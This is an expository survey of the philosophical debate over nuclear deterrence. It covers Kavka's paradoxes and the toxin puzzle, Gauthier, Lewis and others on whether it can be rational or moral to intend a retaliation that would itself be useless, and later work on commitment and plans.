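Kenny thought the best moral case for the deterrent rested on attacks limited to military and economic targets, but he rejected it. Even these attacks would probably kill tens of millions of people in the Warsaw Pact countries. A study based on a British government exercise, in which no bombs fell on inner London, had estimated 5 million deaths in the London area within two months. Kenny concluded that any use of nuclear weapons devastating enough to support the threat would be murderous. If carrying out the threat would be murder, intending to carry it out is also wrong. A government could, without contradiction, keep the weapons and resolve never to use them, but he doubted that they would still deter an enemy who knew of the resolution.

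John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez reached a similar conclusion in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that the Western deterrent involved a conditional intention to kill innocent people, and that governments had to give it up whatever the consequences.

Kenny also argued that a person who is certain the condition will never arise has no real intention, while a person who is less than certain does wrong by forming one. Kavka replied that success need not be certain, only likely enough given what is at stake. This will not persuade an absolutist who forbids the intention as well as the act, but Kavka had recognised in 1978 that such an absolutist rejects the assumption on which the paradoxes depend.

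Other critics used everyday examples. Douglas Lackey imagined someone who resolves to spit in the face of any member of a certain minority he meets, although he is unlikely to meet one. James Sterba described a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot his victim unless the victim hands over his money. Both intentions are plainly wrong, even if nobody carries them out.

Kavka objected that neither example involves preventing a grave injustice, whereas a deterrent intention in a special deterrent situation (SDS) does. He changed the second example so that the victim had stolen the money, and the gunman needed it back to pay for an emergency operation on his child. The threat then no longer seems clearly wrong. But the gunman is threatening the thief, whereas the deterring nation, N, threatens millions of people who have done nothing to it.

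Dworkin's objection concerns these people. He compared two imaginary shields, each able to deflect half of all incoming missiles. One sends them back to their launch sites, and the other sends them to enemy cities. If the enemy's missiles are based near its cities, both shields may kill the same number of civilians. If the enemy then moves its missiles to remote areas, the first shield still serves its purpose although it no longer endangers civilians. The second shield's owner needs civilians to remain in danger, and has to find a way to reach them if they disperse. Dworkin thought only the first shield was permissible, because the second, like an ordinary deterrent threat, endangers innocent people as a means of protecting its owner.

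Dworkin also asked how a government could justify its threat to the people it endangers. It can tell an aggressor that it is acting in self-defence, but it cannot say this to the aggressor's children. It could claim that they benefit from deterrence too, but Dworkin was doubtful, since American disarmament would have removed any danger to Soviet citizens from American weapons. The best argument he could find was that nuclear weapons might protect them from conventional war, and he knew of no evidence that would settle whether they did.

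Kavka replied that the choice between the shields may reveal something about an owner's character without showing that the second shield is impermissible. He argued that a man may save himself by throwing dynamite that is about to explode out of a window, even if it might injure people in the street. This example does not answer the objection, because the man would be just as safe if the street were empty, whereas a threat to destroy cities depends on people living in them. Kavka was more convincing about justification. Societies quarantine contagious people and allow private cars without showing that everyone confined or endangered benefits overall, so Dworkin's requirement seems too strict. But the two men disagreed about whether large enough benefits can justify using innocent people as hostages, and this does not show that they can.

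### Whether real deterrence fits

Seager (1984), in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?*, allowed that deterrence could involve paradox but asked whether nuclear deterrence did. The answer may depend on which paradox is meant. Lee (1985), in *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence*, describes a paradox with the same structure as the moral one, but about whether it is rational to threaten what it would be irrational to do.

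Kavka pointed out that the two versions can arise in different wars. After an all-out attack, retaliation might not be irrational for leaders who wanted revenge and were indifferent to foreign lives, but it would still be wrong. The version about rationality arises more clearly after a limited attack, such as the one in Nitze's scenario.

It is also uncertain whether deterrence does more good than harm, as an SDS requires. Dworkin complained that people who claimed to calculate this were mostly assigning numbers arbitrarily. He quoted a State Department official who had heard years of talk about calculated risk but had "never seen a calculation".

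The fourth condition could also fail. In *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*, a more recent Polish article on the ethics of deterrence, Martyna Pustoszkin considers a second strike that eliminates an aggressor who would otherwise threaten other countries. The defender might then have no conclusive reason to hold back, and there would be no paradox.

The most serious doubt is whether deterrence needs a real intention to retaliate. If Bundy was right that large arsenals deter by existing, a government could deter attack without forming that intention. Kavka examined two policies of this kind. Under No Intention, a state keeps its weapons and war plans, but its leaders do not decide whether to retaliate unless an attack comes. Under Scrupulous Retaliation, it intends to strike only military and economic targets far from centres of population.

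He worried that neither policy would deter a reckless enemy. Deterrence has to work every time, including against future leaders who are more willing to take risks, and a government might recognise such a leader too late, as the democracies did with Hitler. An enemy could also defeat Scrupulous Retaliation by moving its most valuable assets into cities. If either policy made war likely enough, it could put enemy civilians in more danger than a threat against their cities would. Nye (2023) describes a similar tension in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*. Deterrence needs some prospect of use, but weapons that are easy to use could lead to highly immoral results. He thinks this tension has not changed since the 1980s.

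No Intention may still involve an intention to retaliate. Kavka proposed that a group intends to do something if it has the means and a plan to do it and would probably carry the plan out. A state could meet this test even if its leaders had decided nothing. It could also meet the test if every official privately opposed retaliation, as long as each would go along with it in the mistaken belief that the others supported it. Kavka concluded that nobody knew whether the first paradox applied to real nuclear deterrence.

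### Limiting the Wrongful Intentions Principle

In 1978 Kavka saw no satisfactory way out of the paradoxes. A strict utilitarian could accept all three, and an extreme follower of Kant, who cared only about character and the state of the will, could reject them all. But Kavka thought most people's moral beliefs lay between these two positions. He was inclined to make an exception to the Wrongful Intentions Principle, but found the second and third paradoxes much harder to accept.

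Most of the replies concerned the first paradox, which Kavka restated in 1987 as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Retaliation would be wrong.
- Forming the intention to retaliate is permissible.
- Forming an intention to do wrong is wrong.

He thought the American Catholic bishops' letter on nuclear weapons appeared to accept all three. Kenny and the other critics rejected the second claim. Gauthier, who argued about rationality rather than morality, rejected the counterpart of the first.

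Kavka rejected the third and limited the Wrongful Intentions Principle so that it no longer covers deterrent intentions in an SDS. In 1978 he had stated the principle as a ban on intending to do wrong, but he had since changed it to a ban on forming the intention. He could therefore agree with his critics that the intention is bad and that the person who has it is morally flawed, but deny that it was wrong to form it.

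If he is right, the principle cannot show that nuclear deterrence is wrong. Either deterrence works without an immoral intention, or the intention arises in an SDS and falls outside the principle. Kavka did not think this made deterrence permissible, since its harms might still outweigh its benefits or other moral objections might apply. The change also leaves the second and third paradoxes in place, because a good person still cannot form the intention without becoming worse.

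Pustoszkin tries to resolve the first paradox without giving up any of its assumptions. She distinguishes the intention to deter from the intention to retaliate, and proposes that every intention has the moral status of the act it aims at. Deterring an attack is good, so the intention to deter is good, while the intention to retaliate is bad. A leader can act on the intention to deter by bluffing, or by aiming to be ready to retaliate without deciding whether he would. It becomes clear whether he is moral only if deterrence fails and he has to choose.

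This seems to avoid the SDS more than it resolves the paradox, since under the first condition the defender probably has to actually intend to retaliate. A leader who has not decided whether to retaliate is close to following the No Intention policy, and deters only an enemy who is sufficiently afraid of what the leader might decide. But if a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter, her account may describe real leaders better than nation N does.

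Pustoszkin considers leaders who remain undecided about retaliating but instil the intention to retaliate in their staff to make the threat more believable. She follows the philosopher Daniel Farrell, who argued that people who support a policy of deterrence do wrong by morally corrupting the officials who run it. In her view, these leaders would also be doing wrong, though probably less than if they intended to retaliate themselves. They might not be corrupting their staff if Dworkin is right that officers intend only to obey orders.

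## Can it be rational to intend a pointless retaliation? Kavka, Gauthier and Lewis, 1983–1984

Kavka's three moral paradoxes arise because retaliation would kill innocent people, which would be wrong even if the leader who ordered it did not care about them. But an indifferent leader may still face a separate problem about rationality. If retaliating after an attack would only make his own position worse, it is hard to see how he could rationally intend to do it. Kavka found a way to study this problem without missiles, foreign civilians or an enemy.

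### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined an eccentric billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will detect whether she has the intention. The money will reach her account hours before the time to drink, and she is then free to change her mind and not drink the toxin.

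She would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that, so she will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. She therefore decides to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, but then realises that someone who plans to drop an intention doesn't really have it.

Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she bind herself, perhaps by signing an agreement to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink. This commitment, of the kind Schelling described, would work by giving her a reason to drink. Her daughter, a lawyer, points out that the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. A nephew looks for evidence that earlier winners got the money only when they went on to drink,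 but no one has received the offer before her. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink the toxin.

Kavka thought she would probably fail, because the money gives her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. He took intentions to be dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself. If they were instead commands that people give themselves, she could give the command at midnight and collect the money. On Kavka's view, people can't intend to do something just because intending it would benefit them, just as they can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them.

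In *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, Rudy-Hiller (2019) reports wide though not universal agreement with him that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele observes that commentators have mostly asked whether the intention would be rational, and thinks the puzzle also raises hard questions about what intending is.

*Toxic intentions*, however, reports three experiments in which the ordinary concept of intention did not include Kavka's restriction. The results suggest that people regard intentions as just as voluntary as decisions. But an enemy wants to know what a leader is disposed to do after an attack, and evidence about the concept of intention does not show that.

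### From the vial to the missile

The puzzle grew out of a conversation about Kavka's 1978 article on deterrence, and most of its elements have a nuclear counterpart.

| Toxin puzzle | Nuclear deterrence |
|---|---|
| A million dollars | No attack |
| Intending at midnight to drink | Intending, before any attack, to retaliate |
| The brain scanner | The enemy's spies and analysts |
| Drinking the toxin | Retaliating after a first strike |
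| A day's illness | The further loss of 50 in the two-move game |
| The forbidden contracts and hypnosis | Commitment devices, such as automatic retaliation |

The comparison isn't exact, because the scanner never makes a mistake and so the woman can't bluff, whereas a leader who can't form the intention to retaliate may still be able to. The woman's intention is also unconditional, since the afternoon will certainly come. Kavka considered this an advantage of the example, because it shows that the difficulty doesn't come from the "if" in a deterrent threat.

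A more important difference is what each person has gained by the time they have to act. When the woman picks up the vial, she already has the million dollars. If she values the money at 100 and the illness at −10, she ends up with 90 by drinking, far better than the 0 she would have had without the intention. A leader has to retaliate only if his intention has failed to prevent the attack, so he has no gain to offset the harm of retaliating. Even if the woman should drink because drinking is the last step of a plan that made her rich, that reasoning would not apply to a leader whose plan has just failed.

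### Gauthier's case for retaliating

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a leader could rationally intend to retaliate because retaliating would itself be rational. His article "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984) considers a nation that wants as few nuclear strikes as possible, ideally none. Such a nation has no desire for revenge and gains nothing by retaliating.

The payoffs of the two-move game show why the defender should still intend to retaliate. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10 per cent if it does not intend to retaliate and 1 per cent if it does.

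| Policy | Chance of attack | Loss if attacked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intention to retaliate | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Intend to retaliate, and do so if attacked | 1% | 1,050 | 10.5 |
| Intend to retaliate, but hold back if attacked | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

The intention cuts the expected loss from 100 to 10.5. It would be worth having as long as it lowered the chance of attack from 10 per cent to below about 9.5 per cent, since the reduced risk would then outweigh the added loss from retaliating.

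The policy in the last row would be slightly better, but a rational defender can't choose it, because a defender that plans to hold back does not intend to retaliate. If the enemy can tell, the chance of an attack returns to 10 per cent. The woman with the vial had the same problem when she planned to change her mind.

Kavka agreed with Gauthier up to this point. Gauthier then held, controversially, that if it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to act on it. So if the attack comes despite the threat, a rational defender retaliates. He did not deny that retaliating loses 50 and gains nothing. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), quotes an early version of Gauthier's paper, which said that such acts would be irrational "in themselves and apart from the context of deterrence". Gauthier considered them rational in that context because they follow from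 rational intentions.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, presents this as a challenge to the central dogma of instrumental rationality, the theory of choosing effective means to one's ends. The dogma is that it is always rational to maximise one's own expected utility. If Gauthier is right to reject it, the backward-induction argument against deterrence fails. An attacker would be wrong to expect a rational defender to hold back because −1,000 is better than −1,050. The defender would retaliate, the attacker would foresee this, and the threat would be credible without madness, revenge or a doomsday machine.

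Gauthier had the same view of agreements. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. People who keep such agreements have an advantage because others are willing to make agreements with them. According to Stephen Darwall, Gauthier concluded that everyone should accept a theory he called constrained maximization, which requires people to keep mutually beneficial agreements and to maximize their own utility the rest of the time. He then inferred that the theory is correct from the claim that people do better by accepting it.

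In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) raises the possibility that a person might do even better by seeming trustworthy and then cheating. He gives Gauthier's answer, that people are too "translucent" to hide their real intentions reliably. In the nuclear case, the enemy's spies make a defender's real intentions hard to hide. If the spies were easy to fool, a defender could bluff and get the same benefits as if it really intended to retaliate, and Gauthier's argument would not apply.

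### Kavka's objections

Kavka answered Gauthier in 1987. He began by warning against relying on intuitions about criminal punishment, where carrying out a threat may help deter the next offender. Gauthier's cases exclude any such benefit, so a reader who finds retaliation sensible may be thinking of a different situation.

Gauthier had argued that a rational agent judges long stretches of activity as a whole, and so judges an act by the plan it belongs to. Kavka agreed that following plans saves effort and helps people coordinate. But he thought rational people also revise their plans when the stakes are high and they learn something important, as a leader does when deterrence fails. This reply is not entirely convincing. The leader has learned that an attack has taken place, but he made his plan for exactly that event, already knowing that retaliation would then be useless.

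Gauthier also argued that rational agents would be better able to achieve their aims if it were rational to retaliate. Kavka asked his readers to imagine a billionaire who gives fortunes only to people with some trait that everyone agrees is irrational. It might be rational to try to acquire the trait, but the trait would still be irrational, even though it helped people achieve their aims. Gauthier might have answered that this billionaire rewards people for having a trait, whatever they do with it, while an enemy decides whether to attack by predicting what the defender will do.

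Kavka's last argument, which he considered conclusive, returned to the toxin. Suppose the woman has somehow formed the intention to drink it and has received the money. If Gauthier is right, it is now rational for her to drink. Kavka thought it surely is not, which would mean that an intention can be rational to form but irrational to carry out, and that Gauthier's principle is false. But Gauthier later accepted the conclusion that Kavka found absurd, and said that someone who had sincerely formed the intention should drink. The example would therefore refute his principle only for readers who share Kavka's intuition.

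### Lewis's reply

Lewis agreed with most of Gauthier's paper but rejected the inference that retaliating is justified if intending to retaliate is. He also rejected the opposite inference, made by critics such as Kenny, that the intention must be wrong because the act would be. Lewis judged the intention and the act separately. He thought it right to form the intention if a defender needs it to prevent an attack, but wrong to retaliate after the attack because doing so causes useless harm.

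Gauthier had called this position inconsistent, arguing that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy must also accept the actions it requires. Lewis replied that a person can consistently judge that he should form the intention to retaliate and that he should not retaliate, because these are separate acts and any retaliation would come later. Unfortunately, forming the intention may cause him to retaliate.

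This applied to morality too. Lewis pointed out that if a leader's aims are morally good, and urgent enough that pursuing them inefficiently would be wrong, the rational choice is also the moral one.

He also considered an argument that might have helped Gauthier. A leader cannot form an intention just by muttering "I shall". He has to give himself something that would move him to retaliate, presumably a desire. Retaliating would then satisfy that desire and so seem rational. In the two-move game, a new desire for revenge worth 60 would raise the payoff from retaliating to −990, which is better than the −1,000 from holding back. Lewis answered that this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because the desire it satisfies does not fit with the rest of what the leader wants.

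In the same year, Derek Parfit made a parallel argument in *Reasons and Persons*. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational. He says that he loves his children and therefore wants the robber to kill them. Since threats no longer affect him, the robber's best choice is to run away before the police arrive. Parfit called this rational irrationality, because it was rational for the man to take the drug even though what he says and does under its influence is irrational.

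Parfit's man and Lewis's leader both use reason to put themselves in a state in which they will act against reason, the man to become immune to threats and the leader to become able to issue one. Neither has to believe that the later acts are rational. The drug changes what the man is disposed to do without giving him any reason to do it, which the billionaire's contract forbade.

### Judging the person

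The same person performs both acts, though it may be easy to give opposite verdicts on them. Lewis asked what people should think of the crews in missile fields and submarines, and of the President, if the country's safety really required them to intend useless retaliation. They would be great patriots, because they would have protected their country in the best way possible by forming that intention. They would also be "fiends in human shape", because they would be ready to commit massacres for vengeance alone.

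Lewis thought both descriptions would be true. Someone who believes in a last judgment needs a single verdict, because the whole person must go to heaven or hell, but Lewis was an atheist and saw no reason to give one. He compared the case to a conscientious Nazi, who has an admirable sense of duty but a vile idea of what his duty is. Lewis accepted both judgments of the man and declined to say whether he was good overall.

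Lewis did not despise vengefulness as such, and he doubted that people could love their country without any disposition to harm its enemies. He condemned this vengeance because it would fall almost entirely on the wrong people. Most of the dead in Moscow, Warsaw and Prague would be people who obeyed the Soviet leadership out of fear, and he regarded them as its victims.

This way of judging people also answers Gauthier's objection that his critics had to call the same agent both rational and irrational. Kavka replied that the agent is rational when he sets out to change himself and partly irrational afterwards, and that people are often rational at one time and not at another. Lewis thought that most leaders would instead be a mix of good and bad at the same time, because they were more likely to neglect improving themselves than to corrupt themselves on purpose.

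### A choice nobody could knowingly face

Lewis defended the paradox as philosophy but denied that it had anything to do with American nuclear policy. He compared it to a puzzle for Christians, in which the Devil offers to save seven other souls in exchange for one's own. Someone who accepts seems to be both a supreme hero and a damned soul. Lewis thought a Christian should refuse to solve the puzzle, because the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation. He considered it just as preposterous to suppose that a leader could know after a nuclear attack that retaliation could serve no purpose but vengeance.

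A surviving President would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of the country would survive, which way the wind was carrying the fallout or whether the enemy had already done all the damage it could. Surrender might be best, but a counterattack might destroy weapons that the enemy had not yet fired, persuade it to stop or keep it from dominating the postwar world. Lewis concluded that a counterattack might well be right, in the sense of being the best gamble given what the President knew. In the same sense, someone who has locked the only supply of antitoxin in a safe and lost the combination is right to look for a safecracker, although dialling the correct number would be quicker.

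Lewis therefore thought that American leaders and officers should intend to counterattack only if, and only to the extent that, it would be right, and he believed that they did intend this. Such an intention is not paradoxical, because it is right to form it and would be right to carry it out. It would also deter, since even a strike confined to unfired missiles would destroy a great deal around them, and the enemy could never be sure that an angry government would stop there. Here Lewis relied on Bundy's existential deterrence. He thought that any officers who did intend useless slaughter were a needless danger and should lose their posts.

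Kavka and Kenny had both suggested that the paradox would reappear in the worst case, since the United States surely intended to answer an all-out Soviet attack on its cities in kind. Lewis agreed that such a reply could only be vengeance, but he doubted that anyone under attack could tell that the attack was all-out. American war plans did contain "massive attack options", but Lewis thought these showed only that planners like to produce too many options. He also thought the plans would frighten an enemy whether or not anyone meant to use them.

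But uncertainty is not enough to make a counterattack rational. Suppose that the defender loses 50 by retaliating, as before, but has a probability s of saving something worth 500. Retaliating is then worthwhile only if 500s is greater than 50, so s must be above 10 per cent. A President in a bunker could hardly tell whether s was 5 per cent or 20. He would also have to count the foreign civilians he would kill, whom these figures leave out. Lewis claimed only that retaliation might be right, which seems correct, but a leader might equally well conclude that it was wrong.

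His argument is strongest for an attack that leaves the government in chaos. It is weaker in Nitze's scenario, where the President can be fairly confident that firing at Soviet cities will lead to the loss of American ones. A policy of retaliating only when it is right would then rule out an attack on Soviet cities, and Soviet leaders could infer this. They would still have to fear a limited reply, or a President who did not keep to the policy.

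Lewis was not worried about such cases because he thought deterrence was easy. He wrote that the United States had deterred Stalin with an arsenal that was puny by the standards of 1984, and that Stalin's successors did not behave like people who were hard to deter. Kavka wanted a threat that would also work against a future leader more willing to take risks. The disagreement cannot be settled from history, since nobody knows how close Stalin came to attacking or whether the next leader will resemble him.

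### What each side has to accept

Gauthier, Kavka and Lewis could all accept that the intention to retaliate lowers the expected loss from 100 to 10.5, and that carrying it out after an attack loses a further 50. They disagree about whether, if it is rational to adopt a plan, it is also rational to do what the plan requires. Dworkin saw the same disagreement. On his reading, Kavka and Lewis treat the threat and its execution as independent questions, while Gauthier holds that a justified threat needs no further justification when the time comes to carry it out.

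One can also accept Gauthier's link but reason from the act to the intention, a view MacIntosh attributes to Mark Vorobej. On this view, the most useful intention after an attack is to hold back, so retaliating is irrational, and therefore so is intending to retaliate.

| | Forming the intention | Retaliating after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | Rational | Rational |
| Kavka and Lewis | Rational | Irrational |
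| Vorobej | Irrational | Irrational |

Vorobej's position is the simplest, but it means that rational agents who dislike harm can't deter anyone by threatening to retaliate rationally. The other two positions allow for deterrence but have drawbacks.

Gauthier has to accept that a devastating act can be rational when it serves none of the agent's aims. Retaliation loses only 50 in the two-move game, but the losses are larger in Nitze's scenario, where the President loses 150 by giving way and 1,000 if both sides destroy each other's cities. If intending to strike Soviet cities lowers the chance of attack from 10 to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls from 15 to 10, so the intention is worth having. Gauthier's principle then makes it rational, after an attack, to retaliate and lose 1,000 instead of 150, although the policy reduced the expected loss by only 5.

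Gauthier's principle also makes the rationality of retaliating depend on the past. Two presidents could have the same aims, the same weapons and the same ruined country, but one had sincerely intended to retaliate and the other had never made up his mind. On Gauthier's argument, the first president has a reason to launch that the second lacks, though launching would do the same harm in both cases. Promises also give people reasons to act that others do not have. But breaking a promise usually leaves its recipient worse off, whereas nobody is worse off if a president quietly drops a threat that has already failed.

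Lewis and Kavka have to accept that a fully rational leader can't make the threat unaided. Kroon also discusses this apparent inability of rational agents to intend retaliation in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*. A fully rational leader can see that he ought to have the intention, but he would need something like Parfit's drug, a course of re-education, a vengeful deputy or a machine to get the same effect. If none is available and the enemy can see through a bluff, his expected loss is 100, while a vengeful leader's would be only 10.5. Kavka admitted that in a world with enough situations of this kind, the most rational people would be unlikely to do best. He regretted this, but thought that redefining rationality would not help.

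Their conclusions seem easier to accept than Gauthier's. The idea that rationality is sometimes a handicap is unwelcome but not absurd, and governments can look to institutions or machines for help. It is harder to believe that a leader whose threat has failed, and who has nothing to gain by retaliating, would be reasoning badly if he spared several million people. Gauthier himself later treated threats differently. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) built on his earlier argument but departed from it in places, and MacIntosh notes in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that the new theory covered assurances but no longer covered threats.

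## Whether a commitment survives once the threat has failed, 1985–2017

Suppose a leader has managed to form the intention to retaliate, purely to deter an attack, and the attack comes anyway. Her intention can no longer prevent anything. She has no wish for revenge, no machine to fire for her, and enough time to think. Several philosophers after 1984 asked whether having formed the intention could still give her a reason to retaliate. Other writers looked for something else that might motivate her, such as anger.

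### Sticking to the plan

Edward McClennen (1990) gave a general defence of sticking to plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. He compared two ways of dealing with the prospect that one will later want to do something else. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want at each stage and considers only the plans she expects to carry out. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and then carries it out because it was the best plan to adopt, even when the act now looks worse than an alternative. (Policy-level choice, which later writers proposed for artificial agents, is a related idea.)

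In the two-move game, a sophisticated defender foresees that she would not retaliate after a strike, so she rules out the threat. With the probabilities used for Gauthier's 1984 argument, her expected loss is then 100, compared with 10.5 for a resolute defender whose enemy recognises her resolve.

McClennen's case for resolute choice was practical. A sophisticated chooser who wants to keep to a plan has to spend resources on a commitment device, while a resolute one gets the same result without it. Gauthier argues similarly about Kavka's toxin puzzle. He imagines that the person who has to intend to drink the toxin could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning. Most people would agree that a million dollars is worth a bad night as well as a day's illness. Gauthier concludes that it must then be rational for her simply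 to decide to drink, and avoid the bad night.

But the woman on the couch never needs a reason to drink. The comparison shows that resolve would be easier to use than straps if she could rely on it, but it does not explain why she would pick up the glass.

This is easy to explain for everyday resolutions. A man who decides at six o'clock to stop after two glasses of wine still wants a clear head the next day when someone offers him a third glass at ten. His plan still serves its purpose, and he needs resolve only because the wine is in front of him. The plan to retaliate was meant to prevent an attack, so it no longer serves its purpose once the attack has happened. McClennen's point about cost doesn't help at this stage either. The resolute defender has avoided paying for a doomsday machine, but retaliating still leaves her 50 worse off than stopping would.

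### When to think again

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman (1987) explained why people should not keep reopening their decisions. They have little time to deliberate, and they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. A settled intention therefore normally resists reconsideration. Someone who has decided to drive to work over the bridge does not compare routes again at every junction. Bratman judged habits of reconsidering by how well they serve a person's aims in the long run, so a habit can be reasonable even if it sometimes leads to a worse result.

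Some commitments can survive the failure of a threat. An officer with eight minutes to act might follow a plan without reconsidering it, and that would not be unreasonable if following plans this way were a good habit. But a sensible habit would also make people reconsider when the stakes are enormous and they have time, as a British submarine commander would have after spending days establishing that his country no longer exists.

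Bratman also denied that intending to do something creates a new reason to do it. If it did, people could make a foolish act reasonable just by intending it first, which he called bootstrapping. In a 1998 essay, "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention", he considered how people expect to view their decision once the plan is over. The man who accepts a third glass will probably regret it in the morning, which helps explain why he should refuse. The woman who doesn't drink the toxin will be healthy and rich, with nothing to regret. A leader who decided not to retaliate would have much to grieve over, but no obvious reason to regret sparing the other side's cities. On Bratman's account, then, her commitment may lead her to retaliate if she doesn't reconsider, but it gives her no reason to fire if she does.

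### Better off than with no commitment

By 1994 Gauthier had given up part of his earlier view. He still thought a rational person should sometimes keep a commitment even when breaking it would be better for her. But he now held that a commitment binds only if, when the time comes to act, she expects to do better by keeping it than if she had never made it.

He illustrated the test with a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers' crops ripen a week apart, and each farmer does better if they harvest together. The farmer whose crops ripen first promises to return his neighbour's help, but he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so a bad reputation would not hurt him. Once his own crops are in, helping would take work and bring him nothing. The table compares his promise, using figures from a version of the story in Gauthier's paper, with the threat in the two-move game.

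| Commitment | Payoff from keeping it | Payoff from breaking it | Payoff if never made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to help, after receiving help | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Threat to retaliate, after an attack | −1,050 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Both the farmer and the defender would do better to break their commitments. Under the test, the farmer should still keep his, because 8 is more than the 5 he would have had without it, but the defender should not, because −1,050 is worse than the −1,000 without the threat. The last figure in the table assumes that an attack was certain if the defender made no threat. If it was not certain, the threat fails the test by a wider margin.

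Other payoffs would normally give the same result. Someone who has to keep a promise of this kind has already received the other person's help, so she has a gain to set against the loss from keeping it, but someone who has to carry out a threat has gained nothing from it, because it failed. Gauthier concluded that threats are "normally foolish". A rational person who knows she will have no reason to carry out a threat cannot sincerely make it.

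In 1984 he had judged a commitment by what it was reasonable to expect when making it. He now thought that a person whose threat fails learns something new. She may have known that it could fail, but she believed that making it was her best course, and she has now learned that it wasn't. A farmer whose neighbour has come to help, as agreed, has learned nothing of the kind. This strengthens Kavka's point that people should revise their plans when they learn something important. Still, it's debatable how much she has learned, since a threat can fail even if making it was a reasonable risk.

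Gauthier himself showed that the test can cause problems for promises too. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that mutual help will be worth 8 to the first farmer and a 20 per cent chance that it will be worth nothing. His expected payoff is 6.4, which is better than the 5 he gets by harvesting alone, so the promise is worth making. But if mutual help turns out to be worth nothing to him, the test does not require him to keep it. His neighbour, who can foresee this, gets 10 from mutual help, nothing if the promise is broken and 9 by harvesting alone. Helping therefore has an expected payoff of only 8 for the neighbour, so he does not help.

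Gauthier's solution was to apply the test to whole policies. A firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein 2022) considers a similar justification for police use of force. Suppose police would catch more suspects if a rule let them carry out failed threats of deadly force than if it let them only make threats. The rule's overall results could then help justify the use of force, without assuming that making a threat makes it legitimate to carry it out. But the police and the firm can expect many more cases in which their reputation will matter, unlike the survivors of an all-out first strike.

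Gauthier also argued that a rational person could not sincerely make what he called an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on her if she had to carry it out, because the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained her. The threat to retaliate against cities in Nitze's scenario fits this description, since carrying it out would turn a loss of 150 into a loss of 1,000.

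The second strike in the two-move game is harder to classify, because the disaster has already happened and retaliating adds only 50 to the loss. Suppose a government believes that it would have been attacked at once without its deterrent, and that the deterrent brought forty years of peace worth 60. If it now retaliates, its total is 60 − 1,050 = −990. Without the deterrent, its total would have been −1,000, so retaliation passes the test. But the government would have to be at least 99 per cent sure that the attack would otherwise have come. If the chance was only 10 per cent, the expected total without a deterrent would have been −100, and retaliation fails the test by 890.

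Parfit uses an example about resisting threats to explain why Gauthier's earlier view was hard to accept. A man keeps threatening to explode a bomb to enslave another man, who protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. In a momentary lapse, the bomber then threatens to blow them both up unless the other man hands over a coconut. Gauthier's earlier principle implied that it was rational to ignore this threat, even for someone who knew the bomber would carry it out. Under his revised principle, it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better, and someone who is about to be killed for ignoring a threat can hardly believe that.

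Gauthier admitted that, under the revision, a rational person could not make a sincere apocalyptic threat even if nothing else could save her from serious misfortune. He had criticised other theories for making rationality a handicap, and his own now did so in the nuclear case.

### Farrell and Kroon on the angry deterrer

Kavka had accepted this handicap and concluded that a leader might do well to become less rational or less good. Farrell (1998) points out in *A New Paradox of Deterrence* that the principles Kavka attacked serve in many moral systems as "bridge principles", which connect judgements of actions with judgements of people and their psychological states. Without them, one can't infer that someone who is right to form an intention is a good person for having it.

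Farrell argued in 1992 that a person who intends to do something she knows is irrational is already less than rational, because she is willing to do it. He also observed that if her commitment stays as strong until the time to act, and nothing else changes, she will act on it. Kroon answered both points, granting that retaliation would be irrational but arguing that a fully rational person could still intend it.

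Kroon thought the most plausible argument against this view was about how people form conditional intentions. To decide what to do if attacked, a leader has to imagine the attack and choose a response based on what she cares about now. A rational leader will see that retaliating would only add to the misery and will choose to hold back, so it seems she cannot intend to retaliate.

Kroon replied that this leaves out the deterrer's emotions. She imagines an enemy destroying her country after she has done all she could to show how much she wanted to prevent it. The thought makes her angry enough to choose revenge, although she knows it would be irrational. Her anger comes from her own attachment to what the enemy would destroy, so she can recognise herself in the person who chooses revenge. She then makes this response more likely by acquiring the weapons and avoiding delays or reviews that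 would make them hard to use. The enemy can see these preparations and cannot count on her to stay calm.

Kroon contrasts this case with that of a woman called Smith, who would become psychotic if someone did a certain thing to her. She declines treatment because her condition deters people from doing it. Her choice is rational, but she does not intend the psychotic behaviour because, unlike the angry leader, she cannot see herself from the inside as choosing how she would act.

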